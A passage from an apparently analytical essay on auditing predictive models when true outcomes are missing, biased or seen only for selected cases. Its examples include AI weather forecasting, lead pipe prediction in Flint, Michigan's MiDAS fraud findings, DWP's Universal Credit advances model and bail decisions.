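CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*z* ≥ *y*})² d*z*

Here *y* is the measured value, and *F*(*z*) is the probability that the forecast gave to a value of *z* or lower. The term **1**{*z* ≥ *y*} is 0 when *z* is below *y* and 1 otherwise, which is what a perfect forecast would have given. The score adds up the squared difference between *F*(*z*) and this term, so a lower score is better.

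Suppose it will be either 10 or 14 degrees tomorrow, with equal chances. A forecaster who honestly gives each a 50% probability is off by 0.5 over a range of 4 degrees and scores 0.25 × 4 = 1, whichever happens. A forecaster who says 14 degrees is certain scores 0 if she is right and 4 if she is wrong, an average of 2. Statisticians call a score *proper* if, as here, forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

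By these scores, the AI model now forecasts most things better than the physical model does. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors in forecasts several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller. For rain and snow the improvement is about 10%, which gives half a day to a day of extra warning. It predicts the position of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength. ECMWF introduced a second version in May 2026 that also forecasts waves. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave-height errors, measured against satellite readings, are about 10% smaller than the physical model's.

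Outsiders can check such figures, and Kocsis and Baran did so for wind speed at 9,246 weather stations in the second half of 2025. They found that the physical model did better at every forecast range, by about 4% on the CRPS. Both models did worse than a baseline forecast made from the last 50 wind speeds measured at each station. After the researchers corrected each model's forecasts for its recent errors at the same or similar stations, both models beat the baseline for the first eleven days, and most of the gap between the two models closed. The physical model's lead may be partly due to its finer grid, which has points about 9 km apart, compared with 30 km for the other model.

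Lang and Magnusson, who work on the AI model, had also found that it performed worse on wind at weather stations. However, ECMWF's advisory committee noted in October 2025 that it performed better on wind, especially over Europe. These findings cover different periods and places, so they may all be right.

Even in weather forecasting, the record of what happened may not be fully independent of the models being scored. ECMWF scores its forecasts against both measurements and its *analysis*, a complete estimate of the atmosphere's state made by combining measurements with a short forecast from the physical model. The analysis covers the oceans, where there are few stations, but it contains some of the physical model's errors. Lang and Magnusson found that the AI ensemble could look worse than the physical one in the first days of a forecast when they scored both against the analysis. The deficit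 disappeared when they used measurements from weather stations and balloons instead.

A model with good average scores can also fail in cases that matter. Swissinfo's *Swiss study finds AI fails to predict extreme weather events* describes research led by the University of Geneva on three other AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. All three underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and predicted such events too rarely, while ECMWF's physical model did better. A model can also improve in ways that its scores don't reflect. Clare and colleagues report that the new version of the AIFS represents the large-scale rising and sinking of air much more realistically, but that this did not directly improve its scores.

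### Lead water pipes

Anyone who digs up a buried water pipe can see whether it is made of lead, but digging is expensive.

Flint, Michigan, changed its water source in 2014 without treating the new water properly, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. The city then had to replace the dangerous pipes without knowing where they were. The records it found, more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in a basement and some annotated maps, were unreliable. Of 1,489 homes the city had listed as having copper pipes, a quarter turned out to have another material in at least part of the line, according to figures in *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018). The paper presents a model to predict the material from a home's age, value, location and other data.

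The first digs gave reliable results, but the homes weren't representative. Crews found lead in 165 of the first 171 homes, which the city had picked because they seemed likely to have it, and most were in three neighbourhoods. A full excavation cost at least $2,500. Abernethy's team persuaded the city to use a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it out, which could expose a pipe for as little as $250. They used it partly on statistically representative samples of homes. The truck couldn't get through pavement, so 20–25% of attempts failed.

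BlueConduit, the company that the model's developers later founded, gives a hit rate of about 80% for 2016 and 2017, when the city used the model. In 2018 the city brought in an engineering firm that chose homes in its own way, and the hit rate fell to 15%. Under a court settlement in March 2019, Flint had to go back to the model. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, report that the hit rate then returned nearly to its old level. Contractors got $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found a safe one, so with a hit rate *r* the cost of each dangerous pipe removed was

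5,000 + 3,000 (1/*r* − 1) dollars

That is $5,750 at a hit rate of 80% and $22,000 at 15%.

These figures come from people with a stake in the model, and a sceptic might suppose that by 2018 the easy finds had gone. But the firm's choices also provided an unplanned test, because it dug heavily where the model expected little. Webb and colleagues list the five voting precincts where crews dug most that year, with predictions based on earlier data:

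| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Dangerous pipes, predicted | Dangerous pipes, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |

In the five precincts where the model predicted the most dangerous pipes, crews dug only 74 times in the whole year and found them nearly every time, so easy finds remained. The table also shows that the model overestimated the danger in safer neighbourhoods, although it was good at ranking neighbourhoods. Its predictions implied about 300 dangerous pipes among these 1,565 digs, but crews found roughly 130. Nobody would have learned about the overestimate if crews had dug only where the model recommended.

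Water systems across the United States and Canada now use the Flint developers' software, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out*. Detroit is one of the largest users, and the city estimates in *Detroit's lead service line replacement program to use cost-efficient location technology* that it has about 80,000 lead lines. The Rockefeller Foundation, which helped fund the software's expansion, says Detroit raised its replacements from 700 to 8,000 a year and saved an estimated $185 million. Neither figure is a hit rate, and a city can replace more pipes simply because it has more money. The US Environmental Protection Agency describes in a leaflet how such models work but doesn't endorse any technique over another (EPA, 2025).

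Crews can also dig before a model is built. According to Esri, which sells mapping software, crews in Auburn, Indiana, exposed pipes at 341 sites, and the results were then used to train a model for the rest of the town.

New York State's public inventory of water pipes illustrates how errors can go unnoticed when nobody digs to check predictions. Federal rules required every water system to file such an inventory by October 2024, and allowed predictions instead of digging. Sohail (2026), in *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification*, found that New York City had used a predictive model for 43,215 addresses and filed every one as free of lead. Crews who dug or inspected elsewhere in the city found lead in buildings of every period, at rates from 1.5% to 14.5%. The 43,215 addresses are mostly in newer buildings, but Sohail calculates that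 this explains only about a third of the difference in lead rates, and that about 1,150 to 1,450 of the addresses probably have lead pipes under the street.

Sohail does not blame the model. The city may have sent crews to homes where the model's predictions were uncertain and filed predictions only for homes the model had cleared, which would be sensible. Or the filing process may have discarded that uncertainty. The inventory doesn't show which happened, because almost no address has both a prediction and a dig. In 23 of the 153 localities Sohail examined, nobody had physically checked any pipes, so the 40,468 predictions filed there could not be compared with local results.

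The inventory also lists two pipes for each address, one belonging to the customer and one to the city. In New York City the two entries always agree. An archived copy from 2025 has only the customer's entry, and Sohail concludes that somebody later copied that entry, which was a prediction, into the record for the city's pipe. If so, the agreement doesn't confirm either entry.

### When the record is somebody's judgment

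Michigan's unemployment agency asked whether the claimant in each suspicious case had been overpaid and, if so, whether he intended to cheat. Pay records can often settle the first question. The second depends on what the claimant was thinking when he filled in a form, which nobody can inspect directly, so two honest officials may answer it differently.

From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a computer system called MiDAS to make fraud findings, many with no human involvement. The best check available afterwards was for people to re-examine the cases. The agency first reviewed 22,427 computer-made findings and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, responded by calling for a review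 of all the cases.

The full review covered 62,784 cases in which claimants had been penalised and had not appealed:

| How the agency first decided | Cases | Findings of fraud reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The State of Michigan reported the number of computer-only cases and their reversal rate. SBAM, a small-business association, reported the reversal rate for the cases that went to investigators and a total of 43,928 reversals. In August 2017, the state announced that it would refund $20.8 million (Michigan Public, *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases*, 2017). By then, employees were making the findings again, according to FOX 17 (2017).

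If the full review included the first one, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only cases. That is still terrible, but well below 93%. The first batch was evidently not typical, so applying its error rate to the rest would have overstated the problem.

The reversals don't prove that all of these claimants were innocent. Some may have received too much money by mistake, and in other cases the agency may have lacked evidence of intent. The reviewers worked for the agency that had made the original findings, so they may have been reluctant to admit errors, but heavy public criticism may also have pushed them towards reversing findings. They looked only at people the agency had penalised, so their review didn't measure the fraud that MiDAS missed. Even with these doubts, a reversal rate of 85% is high enough to show that the system performed badly.

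The 44% figure is more useful to an auditor because it covers cases in which a human investigator had reviewed the computer's fraud flag and the finding of fraud had stood. An auditor who used the investigators' conclusions as ground truth in 2015 would have marked the computer right every time, but the agency later concluded that more than two in five of those findings were wrong.

A reviewer who has seen the machine's verdict is a poor witness to whether the machine was right. He may read an ambiguous payslip as suspicious because he already expects fraud, or he may be short of time and find that agreeing takes less explaining than disagreeing. The effect on the figures is easy to work out. Let *q* be the true hit rate, and let *a* be the share of wrongly flagged claims in which the official goes along with the flag. If he also confirms all the real frauds,

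recorded hit rate = *q* + (1 − *q*) *a*

In the invented benefits office, *q*, the share of flags that are correct, is 30%. If officials accept half of the wrong flags, the recorded hit rate is 65%, more than twice the true rate. The office could raise the recorded rate without improving the model, for instance by attaching a persuasive explanation to each flag. If the developers then train the next version on these findings, it will learn to repeat the mistakes that officials accepted.

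An auditor can get a less biased record of what happened by drawing a sample of closed cases, removing the model's score and the first official's conclusion, and giving the files to new reviewers. The sample should include some claims that the model did not flag, because otherwise the reviewers can infer that every file they receive was flagged. Other material in a file may still influence them, such as a letter accusing the claimant of fraud.

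She should also give some files to two reviewers separately. How often they agree is an incomplete guide, since people agree by chance. If each of them finds fraud in 20% of files and they choose at random, they will agree on 68% (both say fraud in 4% of files and both say no fraud in 64%). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the agreement observed and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. Two reviewers who agree on 84% of these files have a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If experienced reviewers can't do better than this, their findings are too shaky to reveal a small difference between two models. Some fields can escape the problem with a physical test, as when a tissue sample settles whether a shadow on a breast scan was cancer.

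### Exams that nobody sat

In some tasks the outcome never happens. England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades instead. For each subject, teachers sent in the grade they expected for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils. The model relied mainly on the ranking and the school's results in earlier years, except in small classes, where it gave more weight to the teachers' grades. Nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. After days of protest, the government let pupils keep their teachers' grades where these were higher.

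The model was meant to give each pupil the grade they would have got in the exam, but no record of that grade exists. An auditor could check the national results, which the model was designed to keep close to those of earlier years, but not whether an individual pupil's grade was right. The auditor couldn't treat the teachers' grades as the truth either, because they were also predictions and were much more generous than usual exam results.

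Ofqual tested its method on data from 2019, when pupils had sat exams. But nobody had asked teachers to rank their pupils that year, so Ofqual took the rankings from the exam results. This in effect assumed that teachers would rank their pupils perfectly, which was one of the things most in doubt.

University results could later provide weak evidence of which pupils the model had underrated. A degree tests different things from school exams, and the pupils it underrated most might never have reached university if the government had not changed its policy.

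### Ages that nobody can check

People who seek asylum often arrive without papers, and some say they are under 18. An assessment of their age determines whether they go to a children's home or to shared housing with adults, and mistakes in either direction can be dangerous. In July 2025 the British government said that it would test software that estimates age from a photograph of the face, and that the software could come into use during 2026.

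Each of these applicants has a definite age, but nobody has a reliable record of it. Developers can test the age-estimation software on people whose dates of birth are known and report the average error in years. To apply that figure at the border, an auditor has to assume that the software works equally well on a teenager from Sudan or Afghanistan who has spent months travelling rough. That assumption is hard to check because the people she most needs to test the software on have no birth certificates.

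Software that estimates age from photographs is hard to audit because other methods of assessing age don't establish a person's true age either. Social workers judge age from interviews, appearance and behaviour, while X-rays of teeth and bones give a range that may be several years wide. If the software agrees with social workers, both may be right, or both may be misled by the same feature, such as a tired face. Documents sometimes turn up later, and those cases would be worth collecting, but people who can get papers from home may differ from those who can't. An auditor could still check some useful things, such as whether two photographs of the same person give the same estimate, but could not work out how many children the software had classed as adults.

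### Outcomes that nobody wrote down

Other records are missing only because nobody kept them. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, runs a service that finds candidates for employers. An analyst at the agency turns each employer's vacancy into search terms and enters them in TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst then picks a shortlist for the employer from the profiles the platform returns.

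*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022 in this process, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The agency kept no record of the analysts' search terms or of the people the platform left out. It also did not systematically track what happened after it sent a shortlist. The vendor would not disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates.

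Galdón-Clavell could still compare outcomes for women and men. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those marked as hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But analysts shortlisted women less often than men for full-time jobs (9.0% against 11.9%) and for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 a year (7.4% against 9.4%). Without data on qualifications or experience, Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether these gaps came from the mix of candidates, the platform or the analysts.

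People aged 55 and over are 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the data include none of them. They may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them (the platform lets analysts filter by age), or somebody may have deleted their records while preparing the data. Each explanation would need a different remedy, and the agency's records can't show which is right.

The audit also could not establish whether the service gets people into suitable jobs, which is the first question for an outcome audit. Even the number of people marked "hired" in the data is doubtful, because the agency had no regular way of learning whom employers took on. Unlike the missing exam results, this information exists. Employers know whom they hired, and Spain's social security system records who started work. The agency could easily save the search terms and the full list of profiles for each vacancy, and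 ask employers for the result. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists poor logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI in general, and this obstacle must be one of the easiest to remove.

### Outcomes that are secret

Armed forces that use AI to help choose targets may learn afterwards, from drones or soldiers on the ground, what they hit, but they rarely publish it. An outsider who counts the dead from satellite pictures and local reports still won't know what the software recommended or what the officers believed about the target. During the war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that US officials had blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system the US forces were using, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By 26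 November the Pentagon had not released the findings that might resolve the dispute.

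## Tasks where outcomes are seen only for the cases selected

In many government tasks, nobody knows the truth about most cases, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe. A benefits office learns that a claim is false only if an official checks it. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases him in the meantime. Researchers call the recorded outcome of a case its *label*, and labels that exist only for chosen cases *selective labels*.

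An official or a model picks some cases to be examined or released, and only those cases have recorded outcomes. They are seldom typical, because they were picked for a reason. Yet an auditor later tests a model on them, or a developer trains the next model on them, as if they were typical.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write *Y*\* for the true outcome and *Z* for selection, where *Z* is 1 if anyone observed the outcome and 0 if not. The data then contain only

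*Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*

In a benefits office, let *Y*\* be 1 for a false claim and 0 for an honest one. A false claim that nobody opened has *Y* = 0 × 1 = 0, and so does an honest claim that nobody opened. An auditor who forgets about *Z* will count every unopened claim as honest. If she remembers it, she can write the share of false claims as

P(*Y*\* = 1) = P(*Y*\* = 1 | *Z* = 1) P(*Z* = 1) + P(*Y*\* = 1 | *Z* = 0) P(*Z* = 0)

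where the vertical bar means "among cases with". She can work out everything on the right except P(*Y*\* = 1 | *Z* = 0), the share of false claims among those that nobody opened.

### A heart model that failed on untested patients

Accuracy on the seen cases can be misleading. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The ECGs came from emergency patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models had to predict which of these patients would then get a stent or bypass surgery.

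Among patients who had the test, the models reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77, where random guessing would give 0.5. Among patients who had neither this test nor a stress test, the AUC was 0.38 to 0.48, so in that group the models tended to rank patients who later had serious heart trouble below those who didn't.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to information that doctors have beyond the ECG, such as symptoms and blood results. Doctors are unlikely to give the invasive test to a patient with a normal-looking ECG unless something else is alarming. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore often quite ill, and a model trained on tested patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign, which is wrong for the people whom doctors sent home.

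The untested patients had no catheter results, so the researchers instead scored the models on whether these patients died or had another major heart problem within 30 days. That change of outcome may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, because models trained only on kinds of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 on untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31.

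### What a random sample adds

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims (the numbers are again invented). Its model flags 5,000 of them, and officials confirm that 450 are false, so the hit rate is 9%. The office can't tell whether 9% is good. If 9% of all claims are false, picking 5,000 claims at random would have found about as many.

The office therefore draws 2,000 of the 100,000 claims by lot and has officials check them just as thoroughly. They find 60 false claims, or 3%. The model's hit rate is three times that, so the model does three times better than chance. If 3% of all claims are false, there are about 3,000 false claims in total:

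| | Claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 450 (counted) |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | about 2,550 (estimated) |
| Total | 100,000 | about 3,000 (estimated) |

The model catches 450 of roughly 3,000, or 15%, and its miss rate is 85%. A shorter way to get the same answer is

share caught = (hit rate / base rate) × share of claims flagged = 3 × 5% = 15%

A vendor may advertise a model as "three times better than random". By this formula, such a model catches 3% of the fraud if it flags 1% of claims.

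A different sample of 2,000 claims would have given a slightly different result. With a sample of this size, the true share of false claims is probably between 2.25% and 3.75%, or 2,250 to 3,750 claims, so the model probably catches between 12% and 20% of them. That range is wide, but without the sample the office would know only that the number of false claims was between 450, if all the unflagged claims are genuine, and 95,450, if none are. The model could then be catching anywhere from all of the false claims to less than 0.5% of them.

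The model will also have flagged about 100 of the 2,000 random claims. Officials already check every flagged claim, so the office would learn slightly more by drawing the whole sample from the 95,000 unflagged claims.

An auditor without a random sample might try to correct the figures by weighting. If officials opened one in ten claims from self-employed people and one in two from everybody else, she could count each opened claim from the first group ten times and each from the second group twice. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) develops a refined version of this method for models about to be used in a new place. In tests on intensive-care records, it came closer to the model's true error than simpler corrections did.

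Weighting depends on two conditions. Among claims that look alike in the data, the choice of which to open must be as good as random, and every kind of claim must have some chance of being opened. Ulichney and Coston note that nobody can test the first condition directly from the data. It fails if an official opens a claim because of a strange remark in a letter that was never entered in the database. The second fails whenever an office opens only claims above a fixed score, because claims below that score are never opened, and no weight can make up for their missing outcomes.

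### Universal Credit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a control group of this kind for its best-known model, which scores requests for Universal Credit advances. Claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and repay it later. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). An employee reviews each request that the model scores as high-risk and decides whether to pay.

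Employees also receive a random selection of requests that the model rated low-risk. They see no risk score and aren't told that a request came from the model. This avoids much of the problem in Michigan, where investigators knew that a computer had already flagged the claimant. Some of the problem may remain, since employees still know that something sent them the request.

DWP found that the model was 2.9 times more effective than the random sample at identifying advances that employees then refused. The description of that sample is puzzling. It combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Suppose that means half of each, with refusal rates of *h* among the high-risk requests and *l* among the low-risk ones. The rate in the whole sample would be (*h* + *l*)/2, and

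*h* / [(*h* + *l*)/2] = 2*h* / (*h* + *l*)

can never be more than 2, even if employees approve every low-risk request. To get 2.9, the department must have given the low-risk half more weight, as it should have if most requests are low-risk, or else "equal proportions" means something different. The assessment doesn't explain which.

The ratio of 2.9 also doesn't show how much fraud the model catches, because that depends on the share of requests it flags. The department withholds the scale of use from its entry in the government's register of algorithms, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, saying that publishing it could help criminals. Other sources give only partial figures. Schofield (2025), then the department's most senior official, wrote in a letter to the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that around 7,000 high-risk requests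 were refused over three years. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scored about a million people in one year.

The model scored very roughly 3 million requests in the three years. If employees refused one in ten of the requests it flagged, it flagged 70,000, or 2.3% of the total, and caught about 7% of the requests that employees would have refused had they seen them all. If they refused three in ten, it flagged far fewer requests and caught only about 2%. These estimates assume that the ratio of 2.9, measured in a single year, held for all three. DWP could replace these guesses with a real figure, and publishing the percentage of fraud caught probably wouldn't help fraudsters much.

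A flag counts as correct here if an employee refused the advance. If she refused it because the claimant couldn't find a document in time, the flag would still count as a success for the model, much as an unanswered letter does at the American tax agency.

### Who gets flagged, and how often rightly

The same assessment compares groups of claimants. In the table, a 2 in the first column of numbers means the model flagged a group twice as often as the comparison group. The second column gives the same kind of ratio for the share of flags that ended in a refusal.

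| Group | Compared with | How often flagged | How often the flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
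| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The startling figure for people over 65 is based on just 0.1% of the requests, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit. The figures for those aged 55 to 65 are more troubling. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but its flags for them were correct only slightly more than half as often. DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

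The department was less concerned about couples and people with an illness, because for both groups the two figures are below 1, and it treats figures that move in the same direction as a good sign. I don't find this convincing. A flag on a couple's request was right only about a quarter as often as a flag on a single person's, a worse result than for people aged 55 to 65. The model flags couples a little less often than single people, but on these figures it should flag them much less often.

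The result for nationality is harder to interpret. The National Audit Office (NAO) describes people who aren't UK nationals as over-referred, and DWP also wants to reduce the disparity. But the flags on their requests were right about as often as the flags on others. That could happen if the model treats both groups alike and more false requests come in under foreign identities, including ones made up by British fraudsters. It could also happen if employees are quicker to refuse foreigners, or if the model misses a lot of fraud by UK nationals. The control group shows how many unflagged requests employees refuse, which could help test this last possibility, but the assessment doesn't break those refusals down by nationality.

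In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP had shown the watchdog confidential data, and that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. This rules out the simplest explanation for the disparity, that the model used nationality directly, but it doesn't explain the figure of 2.27. For most legally protected characteristics, including race and disability, DWP had too few answers from claimants to calculate anything.

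### How much fraud there was to find

DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. Because that range starts at zero, it is not much use for judging a fraud model. Schofield explained that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances, so it infers the figure from its wider fraud statistics. It measures other spending much more carefully. NAO's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) found that 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26 was subject to sampling.

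In principle, the model's own control group is a small random enquiry, and with the right weights it would give an estimate of how many requests employees would refuse. But it may be too small, or the checks too quick, to count as a proper measurement.

DWP says the model "contributed to more than halving" the problem. In 2020 the NAO estimated that there had been about 100,000 fraudulent advances over 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. Schofield gives a range of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22, using a wider definition. Most of the fall may therefore have come before May 2022, when the NAO starts counting the model's savings. The ranges for 2021–22 and 2024–25 overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen between those years.

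The savings that DWP can trace directly to the model are small. Schofield put them at less than £5 million over three years, and the NAO at £4.4 million. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculated that they come to at most about £1.6 million a year and asked the department whether they exceeded the cost of the model, but it didn't clarify. These savings figures leave out people deterred by the checks, so the full benefit could be larger. The model also delayed payment to honest claimants whose requests it flagged, typically by one day.

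These figures predate the promised retraining. The later official document, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness. It is dated 10 July 2026, and the Public Accounts Committee published it in September.

### The price of checking people at random

In the invented office, 1,940 of the 2,000 people picked at random had done nothing wrong. At the earlier prices of £60 for each check and £400 saved for each false claim, the sample costs £120,000 and recovers £24,000. The office therefore pays £96,000 net to find out how well its model works, and the checks cause honest claimants worry and delay.

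Some people object that the state shouldn't investigate anyone without a reason. I think this objection is strong when the investigation is burdensome, such as a full tax examination of someone chosen at random, but much weaker when a check takes an employee ten minutes and needs nothing from the claimant. An office can also pay first and check afterwards so that nobody chosen at random has to wait, although recovering money from the few who cheated will then be harder.

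Random checks are fairer than targeted ones in one way, because everyone has the same chance of being picked. In the example, the model's flags led to checks on 4,550 honest people, more than twice as many as the lottery did. If those people are mostly old or foreign, the office needs the random sample to find out whether there was a good reason for that.

DWP will soon face the same choice on a larger scale. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of these reviews find a payment error, so nearly four in five put people through an inquiry that finds no error. According to the NAO, employees and contractors had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025. In a programme of that size, choosing a few thousand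 claims at random would add very little to the burden and give the new model a control group from the start.

### Testing travellers in Greece

An office can combine its random checks with its targeted ones. In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders to tourists but could test only some of them for Covid-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) built a system called Eva to choose whom to test, and describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. Eva ran at all 40 points of entry from August to November.

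Before arrival, travellers filled in a form with their country and region of origin, age and sex. Eva sorted them into types and used recent test results to estimate how many people of each type were infected. It assigned most of the day's tests to the types with the highest estimates, and some to types for which it had little data.

To see why the second group matters, suppose 1,000 recent tests of one type found two infections, while 15 tests of another type found none. The first type is almost certainly low-risk, but the second might be safe or might have an infection rate of one in twenty. A system that tested only the types known to be risky would never collect the data to tell which. Infection rates also changed from week to week, so Eva had to keep testing types that had once looked safe.

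Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the height of the season. They also estimate that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's published Covid figures, which turned out to be poor guides to who was infected on arrival. They designed the system, so they had an interest in the result, but the comparison with random testing was fairly easy because travellers within each type were selected for testing at random, with odds the researchers knew. They could therefore weight the results as described above without assuming that the two conditions held.

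Fraud offices could copy this by giving every claim some chance of a check, with a higher chance for riskier claims, and recording each claim's chance. The Greek task was easier because laboratory results came back within days and a nasal swab is less burdensome than a fraud inquiry.

### Wanted faces in a crowd

Random checks stop working when what an auditor is looking for is very rare. Police in London use cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. When the software finds a match, officers stop the person and check their identity, so they soon learn whether the alert was right. A wanted person whom the software fails to recognise walks on unnoticed. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on the list, stopping 2,000 people at random would inconvenience them all and usually find nobody who is on it.

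The Metropolitan Police's annual report for the year to September 2025 lists 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned, which is impressive for the cases that officers saw. Eight of the ten people wrongly picked out were Black, though ten is a small sample. The records cannot show how many wanted people passed the cameras undetected.

Testers get round this by putting photographs of volunteers on the watchlist, having the volunteers walk past the cameras among the crowd, and counting how many the software recognises. Britain's National Physical Laboratory used this method and reported in 2023 that the software recognised 89% of the volunteers at one common setting. At that setting, it would wrongly pick out about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

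The police's false alert rate was far lower, about one in 300,000, partly because they use a stricter setting. A stricter setting also misses more wanted people, and tests with planted faces are the only practical way to measure how many. Even these tests probably overstate how many wanted people the system catches, because volunteers have no reason to look at the ground or pull up a hood, and the police may have only an old photograph of the person they want.

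The same method can work for other rare events. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images, and a benefits office could send invented false claims through its own system. But the test is only as good as the invented claims, which won't include kinds of fraud the office hasn't thought of.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

A judge can't release defendants at random to see what they do, but researchers found a partial substitute, and so bail became the textbook case of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and introduced a method for it called *contraction*.

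Suppose two judges each hear 100 defendants, and the court assigns cases at random, so their defendants are alike on average. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss their court date. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 of them do. An auditor uses a model to pick which 10 of the lenient judge's 90 releases should have been jailed. That leaves 80 releases, the same number as the strict judge made, and the auditor knows what happened to all of them. If 6 of the 10 people picked had missed court, 12 missed court dates remain, compared with the strict judge's 15. The auditor can therefore conclude that the model did better than the strict judge without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

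The method works only if the assignment of cases is close to random. It also can't test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. The better result in this example came from the lenient judge and the model together, since the judge had already jailed 10 people before the model was given the list. He may have noticed something about them in court that the model would have missed.

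Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied such comparisons to about 550,000 cases in New York City, where judges had released about 74% of defendants and 15% of those released failed to appear in court. One finding does not require filling in missing outcomes. Among the 1% of defendants for whom the model's predicted risk was highest, judges released nearly half, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

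The study's most quoted figures require more assumptions. In a simulation, following the model's ranking cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. The simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. If judges jail people partly for good reasons that aren't in the records, the simulated gains are too large. The researchers used the comparison of lenient and strict judges to check for this, and the model still did better than the judges.

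In another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations did worse than the algorithm when they did so. Some of the other 10% may know something the data don't contain.

Developers who train a bail model, rather than only test one, also have to decide how to treat defendants who were jailed. If they leave these defendants out, the model learns only from people judges chose to release. If they record them all as people who would have fled, the model learns to imitate the judges, including their mistakes. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compared five ways of handling such cases on data from Pennsylvania and asked whether each would be legally legitimate. The legal question matters because a guess about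 what a jailed person would have done may influence whether a later defendant is released.

### Limits on what the unseen cases could be

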